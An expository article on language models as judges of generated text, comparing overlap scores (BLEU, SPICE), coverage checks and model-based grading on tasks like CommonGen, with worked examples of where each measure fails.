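# Language models as pairwise judges of generated text: coverage, appropriateness and the limits of model-based grading

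## How language models came to grade generated text

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes text on request. Since about 2023, researchers have also used these models as graders. They show the model a piece of writing, usually the output of another model, and ask how good it is or whether it is better than a second piece. This is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that does the grading is the *judge*, whether or not it was built for grading. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of text-generation research from 2020 to 2025, applies the term wherever a language model scores, ranks or judges outputs after generation. A text being graded is a *candidate*. A *reference* is a text that a person wrote for the same task. The judge can use it as a standard for grading the candidate, or decide which of the two is better.

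People wanted such graders because much of what they ask of a language model has no answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both answered that the money supply grows, which a simple program could have checked. The team then asked how this would affect a person's daily life, with three examples. LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, gave three near-repetitions of the phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot the team had made from LLaMA, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. Most readers would pick the second reply at once, but a list of correct answers could not have been used to grade it, since an equally good reply might have discussed rents, savings and exchange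 rates.

The same difficulty appears in a much smaller task. In *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a model is given an unordered set of three to five everyday nouns and verbs and must use them all, in any inflected form, in one simple sentence that describes an ordinary scene. For *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, the paper's sample answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The models of 2020 often wrote grammatical sentences in which the dog throws the frisbee or somebody massages a table.

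The dataset holds 35,141 word sets and 77,449 sentences, with about five references for each set in the test portion. In about 97% of those references, the given words appear in a different order from the one the writer saw. Lin and colleagues chose five because the similarity between different writers' sentences levelled off at about that number, but five is still a small sample of the possible sentences that put, for example, a dog and a frisbee in one scene.

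### Scoring by shared words

The older way to grade such a sentence is to have a program compare it with the references. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both count shared *n-grams*, which are runs of one or more consecutive words. For each n-gram length, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then combines these shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. BLEU-4 uses lengths one to four. ROUGE is a family of similar counts that also credit the candidate for how much of the reference's wording it recovers.

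With the sample answer above as the only reference, a nonsensical candidate can get a higher BLEU-4 score than a sensible one. "A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" scores about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the reference contains all ten of its words, five of its nine word pairs, three of its eight three-word sequences and two of its seven four-word sequences. "The dog leapt to catch the frisbee that a girl threw" scores zero, because it shares only three words with the reference ("dog", "frisbee" and "a") and no word pairs.

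Long before language models became judges, researchers had noticed that word overlap can be a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives real examples from captions people wrote for photographs. One caption describes a girl on a tennis court and another a giraffe on a green field, yet the two score as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". Two other captions describe the same picture of chopped vegetables in a pan but have no words in common.

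SPICE compares the scenes that texts describe rather than their wording. It parses each text into a set of small facts: objects (*dog*), objects with an attribute (*dog*, *young*) and relations between objects (*dog*, *catch*, *frisbee*). Synonyms count as matches, but a relation matches only if every element does. Precision P is the share of the candidate's facts that the references also contain, and recall R is the share of the references' facts that the candidate contains. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

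SPICE does better on the two frisbee sentences, though perhaps by less than one might hope. If the parser reads everything correctly and we ignore the word "his", the reference yields five facts: a man, a dog, a frisbee, the man throwing the frisbee and the dog catching it. The nonsense sentence matches the three objects but neither relation. The sensible one matches the dog, the frisbee and the dog's catch, but misses the other two facts because it has a girl instead of a man. Both score 3/5, so SPICE raises the good sentence's score from zero but still doesn't rank it above the bad one. More references would help, since SPICE pools the facts from all of them, but only if one of them included a girl.

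CommonGen provides a direct check on how much these scores drop just because a sentence differs from the references. Lin and colleagues scored each human sentence as if a machine had written it, comparing it with the other human sentences for the same words. On a scale from 0 to 100, people averaged 46.49 on BLEU-4 and 52.43 on SPICE. These sentences were the references themselves, and the team had already filtered out careless writers, so most of the shortfall must come from people choosing different words and scenes.

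Whether a task looks nearly solved can also depend on which score is used. On USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard*, the best system of June 2022 had a BLEU-4 of 44.33, about two points below the human score, but a SPICE of 34.59, almost eighteen points below.

The old scores were still useful, because much of their unfairness cancels out when they are averaged over many sentences. When five graduate students compared 1,500 pairs of CommonGen sentences for plausibility, the resulting ranking of six models had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by SPICE and 0.78 with the ranking by BLEU-4. Six models is a small sample, and a score that ranks systems in roughly the right order may still be wrong about a particular pair of sentences. SPICE also ignores fluency, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a system could game it by producing the right objects and relations in bad grammar.

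Later surveys still find limited uses for overlap scores. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes BLEU and ROUGE as useful for surface checks but often only weakly correlated with human judgment on complex or creative tasks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises using an overlap score alongside the judge wherever references exist, because the score can catch text in the wrong variety of a language. Most open-ended chat questions have no reference answers, however, so overlap scores can't be computed for them.

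### The judge and its three forms

The alternative was to ask people, which is slow and expensive. In March 2023 the group behind the chatbot Vicuna tried asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post that announced the chatbot, GPT-4 helped write 80 questions in eight categories, five chatbots answered them, and GPT-4 then read the answers two at a time and gave each a mark out of ten. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The post calls this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", and the group had already noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging answers about code and mathematics.

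According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), G-Eval also had GPT-4 grade text that year, giving it explicit criteria and a form to fill in but no reference text. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted language models to stand in for the people whose preferences researchers use to train chatbots, then used the same simulated annotators to evaluate the results.

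The Vicuna group followed its blog post with the first systematic study of the method, and that study, by Zheng and colleagues, sets out three forms of judging that researchers still use:

- In *pairwise comparison* the judge sees a question and two candidates, and answers that A is better, that B is better, or that they tie.
- In *pointwise scoring*, which the study calls single answer grading, the judge sees one candidate and gives it a mark, for instance from 1 to 10.
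- In *reference-guided grading* the judge also sees a model solution. This can accompany either of the other forms.

Pairwise comparison becomes unwieldy as the number of systems grows, because every system has to be compared with every other. With 80 questions, six systems (15 pairs) require 1,200 comparisons, and twenty systems (190 pairs) require 15,200. A common solution is to compare every system with the same baseline. Dubois and colleagues compared every model with one older OpenAI model and reported the *win rate*, the share of instructions on which the judge preferred the newer output. The current CommonGen leaderboard uses a human-written sentence as the baseline.

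Pointwise scoring needs only one reading per candidate, but it may miss a small difference between two good texts. Zheng and colleagues also expected its scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changed. The third form gives the judge a reference answer, which in one version of their mathematics tests was the judge's own. The judge first solved the problem alone, and the researchers then added its solution to the grading prompt.

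A pairwise prompt can be very short. For the running example it might read:

> Each sentence below should describe an everyday scene using the words dog, frisbee, catch and throw. Which sentence does this better? Ignore their order and length. Give a one-sentence reason, then finish with A, B or tie.
>
> Sentence A: A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it.
>
> Sentence B: The dog leapt to catch the frisbee that a girl threw.

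A reply in the required form would be: "Both sentences use all four words, but a dog cannot throw a frisbee to a man. B." The last letter is the verdict, and a program can collect thousands of them. The prompt in Zheng and colleagues has the same parts but is longer. It lists qualities to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and calls for a short explanation before the verdict. It also includes an instruction to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, though the judge may not follow it.

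With such a prompt, the judge can consider things that no overlap score measures, such as what dogs can do, without needing a reference text. It also gives a written reason for its judgment. Zheng and colleagues count these explanations and the method's scalability as its two main benefits.

### A stronger grader, and a cheaper one

The early judges were mostly much stronger than the models they graded. GPT-4, for example, graded chatbots that university groups had built on LLaMA for a few hundred dollars. Part of the reasoning was that being able to write a better answer helps a judge recognize a wrong or thin one. Developers had also often trained the judge models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs people prefer. Zheng and colleagues argued that such models were therefore already strongly aligned with human taste. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed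 with people more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Even in the founding study, the judge was not always stronger than the models it graded. GPT-4 judged answers from six models, one of which was GPT-4 itself. The examiner argument assumes a stronger judge, so it does not cover cases where a model grades itself or an equal.

Model judges were much cheaper and faster than human ones. Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 simulated comparisons at $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that grew out of the same work, lists $300 and roughly ten hours for 1,000 human judgments, against $13.60 and 24 minutes for its GPT-4 judge. Llama 3 70B, an open model, cost 40 cents. At those prices a developer can test every small change to a model, which would be too expensive with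 paid annotators.

The price per verdict leaves out the cost of first checking the judge against people. *AlpacaEval* uses 20,000 human annotations for this check, which would cost about $6,000 at $300 per thousand. That is a modest sum if one check serves for every later use, but the documentation recommends that users validate the judge again on their own instructions. It also warns against letting a judge replace people in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

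An example from Zheng and colleagues shows why a model's verdict may need to be treated with care. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One candidate answer gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 chose the second, called it correct, and wrote out a sum that ended in 295. The true total is $280, which GPT-4 found when given the question without the candidate answers. Its preference is perhaps defensible, since $295 is closer, but anyone who took it to mean that the second answer was right would have been misled.

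Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, identify four assumptions behind the use of judges: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. One can begin to check the last two by measuring time and cost. The first two are harder to check because a judge's answer is just a letter, which doesn't show whether the judgment rested on the right things. This raises the question of when a judge's preference for A is a good reason to think that A is better.

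## Coverage as an automatic score

A simple program can measure *coverage*, the extent to which a text contains the required content. If a sentence has to contain *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, the program counts how many of the four words appear in it.

Two different scores go by that name. *Mean coverage* is the average share of required items present in each text. *Full coverage* is the share of texts in which every required item is present. For N texts, each containing m of its k required items:

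- mean coverage = the sum of m/k over all texts, divided by N
- full coverage = the number of texts with m = k, divided by N

The choice between them can reverse a ranking. Suppose that systems X and Y each write a sentence for the same three word sets:

| Required words | System X | Present | System Y | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, frisbee, catch, throw | The boy throws a frisbee and the dog catches it. | 4 of 4 | The dog catches the frisbee. | 3 of 4 |
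| car, drive, road, water | A man drives his car along a road covered in water. | 4 of 4 | A man drives his car along the road. | 3 of 4 |
| hand, sink, soap, wash | The girl washes her face. | 1 of 4 | The girl washes her hands with soap at the sink. | 4 of 4 |

X has a mean coverage of (4/4 + 4/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 75%, and Y has (3/4 + 3/4 + 4/4) / 3 = 83%. Full coverage is 2/3 = 67% for X and 1/3 = 33% for Y.

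The better score depends on how much an omission matters. If someone needs all four words, they have to rewrite a sentence that has only three, so full coverage is the natural choice. A match report with nine of the ten facts is still useful, but full coverage would score it the same as a report with none. Mean coverage can also give too favorable an impression. With four-word sets, it is 97% even if 12% of the sentences are missing one word.

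CommonGen has used both measures. Lin and colleagues reported mean coverage in 2020, but USC INK Lab's current leaderboard reports full coverage, counting only the examples in which all the words appear, so old and new figures can't be compared directly. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also uses full coverage. *CQ4OE* (2026) reports both, which seems the safest practice. *CQ4OE* tests whether language models can draw up an ontology (a formal vocabulary for a field) from a list of questions that the ontology should be able to answer. It counts a required term only if the model produced it for the right question.

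Neither score penalizes additions. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand new Korean words, has them name the older words behind a coinage. It pairs coverage with precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, because otherwise a model could do well by listing every word that seemed possible. In CommonGen, the limit of one short sentence leaves less room for additions, though a nonsensical sentence can still have full coverage.

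### Matching the words

A search for the exact string "throw" would miss "threw", which the task allows. The usual program therefore works on dictionary forms, or *lemmas*. Ai2's *CommonGen-Lite*, a 400-example version of the task from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a check that goes roughly like this:

1. Label each word in the sentence with its part of speech and reduce it to its lemma. "Threw" and "thrown" both become *throw*.
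2. Look for each required word among the lemmas. If all of them are there, the example counts towards full coverage.
3. Test whether each required word occurs as the part of speech that the word set specifies.

"The dog leapt to catch the frisbee that a girl threw" becomes *the, dog, leap, to, catch, the, frisbee, that, a, girl, throw*, and all four required words are in the list.

The part-of-speech test catches sentences that include a required word but use it as the wrong part of speech. For example, one word set includes *pile* as a noun, but Llama 2 used it as a verb, writing about an old man who knits a hat "while piling up the ones he already has". Such errors are common enough to matter when comparing systems. In Ai2's results, GPT-3.5 includes all the words in 92.11% of examples but uses them all as the right part of speech in only 83.00%. For the human sentences, the figures are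 99.00% and 98.11%.

### The sewing machine

One word set is *demonstrate*, *machine*, *sew* and *use*, with *sew* as a verb. The model Yi-34B-chat wrote "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine", and the program marked the sentence as incomplete. GPT-4's sentence for the same set also mentions a sewing machine, but ends with "by sewing a piece of fabric", and it passed.

The program accepts "sewing" as a form of *sew* after "by" but not before "machine", probably because it labels "sewing" in "sewing machine" as a noun. The lemma would then be *sewing*, which doesn't match *sew*. Five of the ten models failed on this set in this way. A sixth failed because it wrote "useful", which is not a form of *use*.

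There is a good case for the program's answer, because the tailor's sentence mentions a sewing machine but nobody in it sews. The task is to combine actions and objects into a scene, and a sentence that uses an action word only to name an object leaves out that action. The prompt also labels each word as a noun or a verb, so the intended use was clear.

But a reader of the tailor's sentence knows that the demonstration is about sewing, and "sewing" looks like one of the inflected forms that the rules allow. Requiring a separate verb also encourages repetition, as in the human reference, "She used the sewing machine to demonstrate how well she could sew", which is a little clumsy. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred only two of the ten model sentences to this reference, and the program had marked both as incomplete. GPT-4 was instructed to favour sentences with all the words in the correct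 part of speech. It may have accepted "sewing machine" as enough, or it may have favoured a natural sentence despite the omission, but the verdict alone doesn't show which.

The strict answer seems better under the task's rules, because the word set specifies a verb. But then the error is using the wrong part of speech, and the program also records a missing word. The sentence fails both tests for the same error, and the leaderboard multiplies the percentages from both tests into its total.

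The program is also less consistent than a strict rule should be. It accepts "the suspended rope" as a use of *suspend* but rejects "the knitted hat" as a use of *knit*, although both phrases put a past participle before a noun. Accepting both or rejecting both would be defensible, but it is hard to see a reason to treat them differently.

Looser matching makes sense when the required item is an idea and its grammar doesn't matter. *HIVMedQA* (2025), which tests models on questions about HIV care, reduces "diagnosed", "diagnosing" and "diagnosis" to a single form and also accepts synonyms. A rule like that would probably accept the sewing machine. CommonGen's check has no such tolerance, which may be why *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* found that coverage fell as candidate sets contained more paraphrases, since a paraphrase often replaces a word with a synonym.

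### Words in a given order

Coverage can also require the words to appear in a given order. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) took the 192 four-word sets in CommonGen-Lite and asked models to use the words in a stated order. Each set has 24 possible orders, which makes 4,608 ordered sets, and six prompt wordings bring the total to 27,648. They tested 36 models, with and without the phrase "in the specified order" in the prompt.

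If the words must appear in the order *dog, catch, throw, frisbee*, the sentence "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" fails even though it contains all four, because "frisbee" comes before "throws". "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" passes if "thrown" counts as a form of "throw".

The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, used all four words in 98.91% of its sentences and put them in the right order in 74.44%. Without the instruction about order, only 19% of its sentences had the words in the right order, so the model was clearly responding to the instruction. GPT-4o got the order right in 53.34% of its sentences, and only five of the 36 models did so in more than half.

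The task is difficult partly because models revert to the most natural word order. Given *dock*, *dog*, *jump* and *water*, Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders of the words. Its ordinary coverage on that set is 100%, but its ordered coverage is 1/24, or about 4%.

Sakai and colleagues describe their unordered figure as the average percentage of words included, which would be mean coverage, but their arithmetic fits full coverage, the share of sentences with all four words. They give Llama 3.1 405B an "ordered rate" of 75.26%, which is 74.44 divided by 98.91. If 98.91% is full coverage, the ordered rate is the share of the sentences with all four words that have them in order. The division would have no clear meaning if 98.91% were an average over words.

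The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Among prompts without the phrase about order, the two that ask for a sentence "about" the words averaged 77% to 78% unordered coverage across the models, while the four that ask for a sentence including or mentioning all the words averaged 81% to 86%. Some apparent omissions may therefore occur because the prompt didn't plainly ask for every word.

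In a further test, the team showed each model a sample answer, "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick". Copying that pattern makes it possible to put the words in any required order without describing a scene. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose to 87.79%, but 30 of the 36 models did worse than before, often because they kept writing natural sentences.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so 75% is a poor guide to what current models can do. Even then, o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, reached 84.70% on one of the six prompts, compared with 43.27% for GPT-4o-mini.

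The study ran 36 models on 27,648 prompts, which produced nearly a million sentences, not counting the runs without the phrase about order. Grading them once with a model would cost about $13,500 at the $13.60 per thousand that AlpacaEval's documentation lists for its GPT-4 judge, while matching lemmas costs almost nothing. Sakai and colleagues decided against a model judge partly because of the volume of text and partly because the field had no standard way of using one.

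The program also gives the same answer every time, as long as nobody changes the software that labels the words. Anyone who doubts an answer can trace how the program reached it. People can argue about the sewing machine because they can read the rule.

### Facts in longer texts

Matching works when the required items have a recognisable form. *KoNeoBench* scores its lists of source words by coverage and precision, but uses Gemini to judge definitions of new words, because two correct definitions may share few words.

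Longer texts often have this problem. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had models turn structured data into prose. One input is the record of an ice hockey match, which gives the start as "2023-11-28 12:30:00" and lists each team's goals by period. The model's summary gives the date as 28 November 2023, which a string search would miss, and the final score as 1-2, but leaves out the goals by period. A lemma check cannot determine whether that is an omission, because the answer depends on what a short match summary should contain.

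A model can decide which generated points match the reference points, and coverage is still a count of the matches. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, had models list the weaknesses of 2,700 machine-learning papers. The reference lists, with about 19 points per paper, came from the papers themselves and from reviewers' comments. A judge compared the generated points with the reference points by topic. A judge that accepts "the dataset is small" as a match for "the results may not hold in other languages" will produce a much higher coverage score than a stricter one.

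Song and colleagues instead asked for one coverage estimate for the whole text. They had trained small models to make fewer factual errors and wanted to be sure that the models weren't simply writing less. Their worry was reasonable, because in a side experiment, a model trained on restaurant descriptions made no errors in its hockey summaries but scored only 2.56 out of 5 for coverage. The same model trained on a wider range of facts averaged 0.02 errors per summary and scored 3.99.

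The judges were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read the data and the text, gave a score from 1 to 5 and an estimated ratio from 0 to 1, and listed up to three important points missing from the text. A score of 5 meant that the text covered roughly 90–100% of the important content, and a 3 meant 40–70%. For descriptions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, every fact in the input counted. For the other four kinds of text, the judge had to decide what was important. The prompt included instructions to ignore style and not to reward length.

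The table shows how closely the two judges agreed. The per-text columns give Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The per-system columns give the correlation between the judges' average marks for the four systems tested. The bottom row pools all five kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Per text: score | Per text: ratio | Per system: score | Per system: ratio |
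|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 0.744 | 0.835 | 0.000 | 0.789 |
| Phone specifications | 0.617 | 0.670 | 0.974 | 0.987 |
| Chart captions | 0.525 | 0.504 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.373 | 0.472 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| Ice hockey summaries | 0.283 | 0.524 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.959 | 0.961 |

The pooled per-text figures, 0.732 and 0.794, are higher than those for every kind of text except the Wikidata descriptions, probably because some kinds are much easier to cover than others. In the side experiment, for example, the better model scored 4.61 on Wikidata and 2.76 on weather. Two judges can agree that weather forecasts leave out more than Wikidata descriptions but disagree about which forecast leaves out the most. For anyone grading only forecasts, the forecast figure of 0.373 is more relevant than the pooled ones.

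Hockey has the lowest agreement on the scores of single texts but a perfect system-level correlation. The judges often differed about a particular summary, but each system's average covers about a hundred summaries, so many of the differences cancel out. On Wikidata, the judges agreed well on single texts, but the system-level correlation was lower because all four systems had average scores close to the maximum, with almost no difference to rank them by. The finer ratio still recovered part of the ranking.

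I would trust these scores to compare systems, but not to decide whether one hockey summary had left out something important.

 

The comparison covers only four systems for each kind of text, and two judges' scores can correlate highly even if one judge is consistently harsher. Agreement between two models also doesn't show that people would agree with either of them.

Coverage scored this way is a model's judgement, open to the same doubts as any other. The list of missing points restores some of the transparency of the word check, because a reader can use the data to check whether the facts listed with a low score are really missing from the text. When the judge gives a 5 and lists nothing, the reader has to accept the score or go through the data again.

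## Appropriateness and what coverage misses

A sentence can have full coverage and still be no use to anyone. "A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" contains all four required words, so it passes the lemma check. It fails on *appropriateness*, which is whether a text uses its content sensibly, naturally and in a way that suits the task. For a CommonGen sentence, that involves four things:

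- *Grammatical form*: the words fit together by the rules of the language.
- *Plausibility*: the scene could happen and, for this task, commonly does.
- *Natural use of words*: each required word does a job that speakers normally give it.
- *Fit to the task*: the text is of the kind requested, here one short sentence about an everyday scene.

A sentence can pass any one of these tests and fail another:

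| Sentence | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The dog catch the frisbee that a girl throw. | plausibility | grammatical form |
| A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it. | grammatical form | plausibility |
| In the gym, the athlete climbs the rope and suspends himself from the ceiling. | plausibility | natural use of words |
| My favorite words are dog, frisbee, catch and throw. | grammatical form | fit to the task |

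GPT-3.5 wrote the gym sentence, which comes from Ai2's results. An athlete can hang from a ceiling, but people seldom say he suspends himself from it. The program found all five required words in the right part of speech, but the judge preferred the human reference, in which boys climb a rope "suspended from the gym ceiling".

The four parts correspond fairly closely to separate entries in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a catalogue of 111 quality criteria drawn from surveys of published evaluations. Grammaticality concerns only form, while semantic correctness concerns only content, including common-sense knowledge of the world. Correctness of outputs often concerns whether the text is of the right type. Naturalness has to be judged in context. A question about whether your bank account is overdrawn is good English,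 but it would be unnatural in the middle of a recipe.

Fluency, as Belz and colleagues use the word, is how well a text flows without making the reader stop, and it differs from appropriateness. A fluent text can still be nonsense, like the sentence about the dog that throws a frisbee. "The dog catches the frisbee that the boy whom the girl taught throws" is grammatical and describes an ordinary event, but most people will have to read it twice. That difficulty makes a text less natural, so fluency and appropriateness overlap.

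Truth is a separate criterion too. A CommonGen sentence about a dog doesn't refer to any particular dog, so it has no facts to get right. A hockey summary does, but it reads just as naturally if it gives the score as 2-1 instead of 1-2. "Dogs catch frisbees better than they throw them" is true, natural and includes all the given concepts, but it doesn't describe a scene.

Published evaluations often blur these distinctions. Belz and colleagues quote one paper that defines fluency as being grammatical and well-formed and another that also requires correct logic. The survey *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found that nearly half of the criteria called "fluency" were actually grammaticality or naturalness. It groups appropriateness with overall quality, as a general opinion of the text.

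Prompts for judges can define the same criterion in different ways. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) lists a short definition of fluency, which covers grammar and good writing, and a longer one that adds clear meaning and counts unfamiliar phrases as a fault. A nonsensical sentence could pass under the first and fail under the second, so a fluency score means little without the definition the judge was given.

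Plausibility is also a matter of degree. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) measured how people and language models rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, with and without written arguments. On average, arguments for an answer raised both groups' ratings, and arguments against it lowered them. Someone who thinks of a trained dog flinging a frisbee with its mouth may find the sentence about the dog and his man more plausible. There may be no fixed point at which such a scene becomes implausible, and a judge's verdict could depend on which considerations come up.

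### Nonsense with every word in place

Tianhui Zhang, Bei Peng and Danushka Bollegala tested what coverage misses almost as a by-product. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, they wanted to know whether bad sentences could fool the scores that measure variety, so they needed some sentences that they knew to be bad. For each of the 1,497 word sets in CommonGen's test portion, they had GPT-4-turbo write four normal sentences. They then produced three kinds of bad ones:

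- *Deliberate nonsense*: GPT-4-turbo wrote four sentences that conflict with common sense, with instructions to include all the required words in each.
- *Shuffled nouns*: a program rearranged the nouns and pronouns within each normal sentence at random and left the other words where they were.
- *Shuffled words*: a program put all the words of each normal sentence in random order.

The team repeated this with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured full coverage and had GPT-4o compare the outputs with human references. The *win-tie rate* is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins or ties.

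| Sentences | Example | GPT-4-turbo: coverage | GPT-4-turbo: win-tie | Qwen2.5-14B: coverage | Qwen2.5-14B: win-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The dog catches the frisbee after I throw it. | 86.5% | 58.7% | 62.0% | 44.0% |
| Deliberate nonsense | A frisbee decides to "throw the dog sky-high so it could catch the stars". | 95.4% | 1.3% | 73.8% | 1.4% |
| Shuffled nouns | The frisbee catches the it after I throw dog. | 85.2% | 4.9% | 60.9% | 3.7% |
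| Shuffled words | catches I dog frisbee it throw the the after | 79.6% | 0.3% | 55.7% | 0.1% |

Llama's results have the same pattern. Coverage rose from 60.7% for its normal sentences to 78.6% for its nonsense, while the win-tie rate fell from 30.1% to 2.7%. The paper multiplies the two figures to get an overall score, which it lists as 18.3 for the normal sentences and 18.1 for the nonsense. The 18.1 is probably a misprint, because 78.6% of 2.7% is 2.1%.

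Nonsense had the highest coverage with all three models, perhaps because it lets a model put an awkward word wherever there is room for it. In a sensible sentence, somebody has to throw the frisbee and the dog has to catch it, but in one nonsense example a dog learns to throw sunlight during breakfast. *Dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* go together so easily that the normal sentences for that set also include all four. The difference must therefore come from harder sets, where a model may leave a word out to keep the sentence sensible. GPT-4-turbo's nonsense was also longer, averaging 15.1 words against 12.9.

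Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The normal prompt calls for four short sentences that contain all the required words, which a model could take to mean that the four together must contain them. The nonsense prompt requires all the words in each sentence.

Coverage fell by almost seven points when the words were shuffled, even though shuffling neither adds nor removes words. The likely cause is the one behind the sewing machine problem. The program probably gets more parts of speech wrong in a scrambled sentence, and so misses some lemmas. If so, tagging errors alone can lower coverage by that much, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in coverage.

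### The argument for a judge

When the program shuffled the nouns in GPT-4-turbo's sentences, coverage fell by 1.3 points and the win-tie rate by 53.8. Each sentence kept the same words, so the judge's verdicts must depend on more than which words are present. With deliberate nonsense, coverage rose while the win-tie rate fell sharply, so a developer who chose between the normal and nonsensical sentences by coverage alone would pick the nonsense.

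The deliberate nonsense is the most informative case because its sentences are grammatical. A grammar checker could have rejected most of the shuffled sentences ("tries to catch I"), but it would have accepted one in which a frisbee throws a dog. GPT-4o was evidently responding to meaning of some kind.

However, the model may not have been responding to what dogs and frisbees can do. The nonsense is full of stars, dreams and midnight gatherings, and this vocabulary alone might mark it as something other than an everyday scene. "A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" would be a harder test, since all its words fit an everyday scene.

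People also notice a gap between coverage and sense in much less extreme texts. *BOOST* (Tian, Zhang and Peng, 2023) used a small auxiliary model to steer a larger one as it wrote CommonGen sentences. One version rewarded sentences for including the required words, and another for scoring high on an automatic common-sense scorer. Crowdworkers then rated how sensible the sentences were, from 1 to 4.

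The team tried both versions in five setups, based on GPT-2, Flan-T5 and Alpaca. In all five, the version rewarded for words had higher coverage and a lower common-sense rating than the version rewarded for sense. With GPT-2, the version rewarded for words had 96.1% coverage and a rating of 2.38, while the other had 90.9% coverage and a rating of 2.64. GeLaTo, another GPT-2 system designed to satisfy such constraints, had 99.3% coverage but a rating of only 2.45.

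In each setup, though, the model with no steering had both the lowest coverage and the lowest common-sense rating, so rewarding coverage alone still raised the ratings a little. Tian and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between BLEU-4 and coverage, but −0.08 between BLEU-4 and the common-sense ratings. The team warns that ratings from different setups aren't comparable, so the second figure may be less informative than it looks. Pooling the ratings could hide a relationship within each setup.

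Coverage can also add information that a judge misses. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on chains of reasoning, the written steps by which a model works towards an answer, after deleting some of the middle steps. The judges scored coverage too generously, even when 70% of those steps were missing, and their rankings of the chains by completeness matched the true order only weakly. *C2-Faith* attributes this to judges treating surface coherence as evidence that nothing is missing. A simple count is useful for text that reads smoothly but leaves something out, at least when the required items are words that a program can find.

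### Telling two sensible sentences apart

Zhang and colleagues' bad sentences were very bad. A judge that could only recognize gibberish, such as a frisbee catching the stars, would lower the win-tie rate in much the same way. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose between two texts that both make sense, which is the choice people usually need help with.

*Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) includes a task that asks a model where farmers with newly harvested crops are. The model should rank "farm" above "truck", though both are possible. The paper argues that asking a language model for a verdict may not be the best method, because the task is to discriminate between options, while the model generates text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more varied, it mostly chose the second, a weakness that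 tests using gross nonsense might not expose.

The same experiment does include some milder changes. The team replaced some of the four normal sentences with paraphrases of others in the set. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo:

| Set of four sentences | Average length in words | Coverage | Win-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 12.9 | 86.5% | 58.7% |
| One paraphrase | 12.9 | 83.1% | 56.5% |
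| Paraphrases of two sentences | 13.8 | 75.6% | 43.6% |
| Two paraphrases of one sentence | 14.4 | 75.1% | 38.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge implicitly takes diversity into account, although its instructions don't mention diversity. That could be right if GPT-4o read each set as a whole, but the team doesn't report how it presented the sets. CommonGen's official prompt presents only two sentences for comparison. A judge given that prompt unchanged couldn't detect near-copies within a set, so it couldn't penalize them.

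The fall in coverage could explain some of the drop. If a sentence with a missing word always lost, and complete sentences won or tied as often as before, the win-tie rate would fall from 58.7% to 58.7 × 75.1 / 86.5 = 51.0%, about 8 of the 20 points lost. Even if every newly incomplete sentence had previously won or tied, the fall in coverage would account for only 11.4 points. The true contribution is probably smaller, since the judge sometimes prefers an incomplete sentence, as in the sewing machine example.

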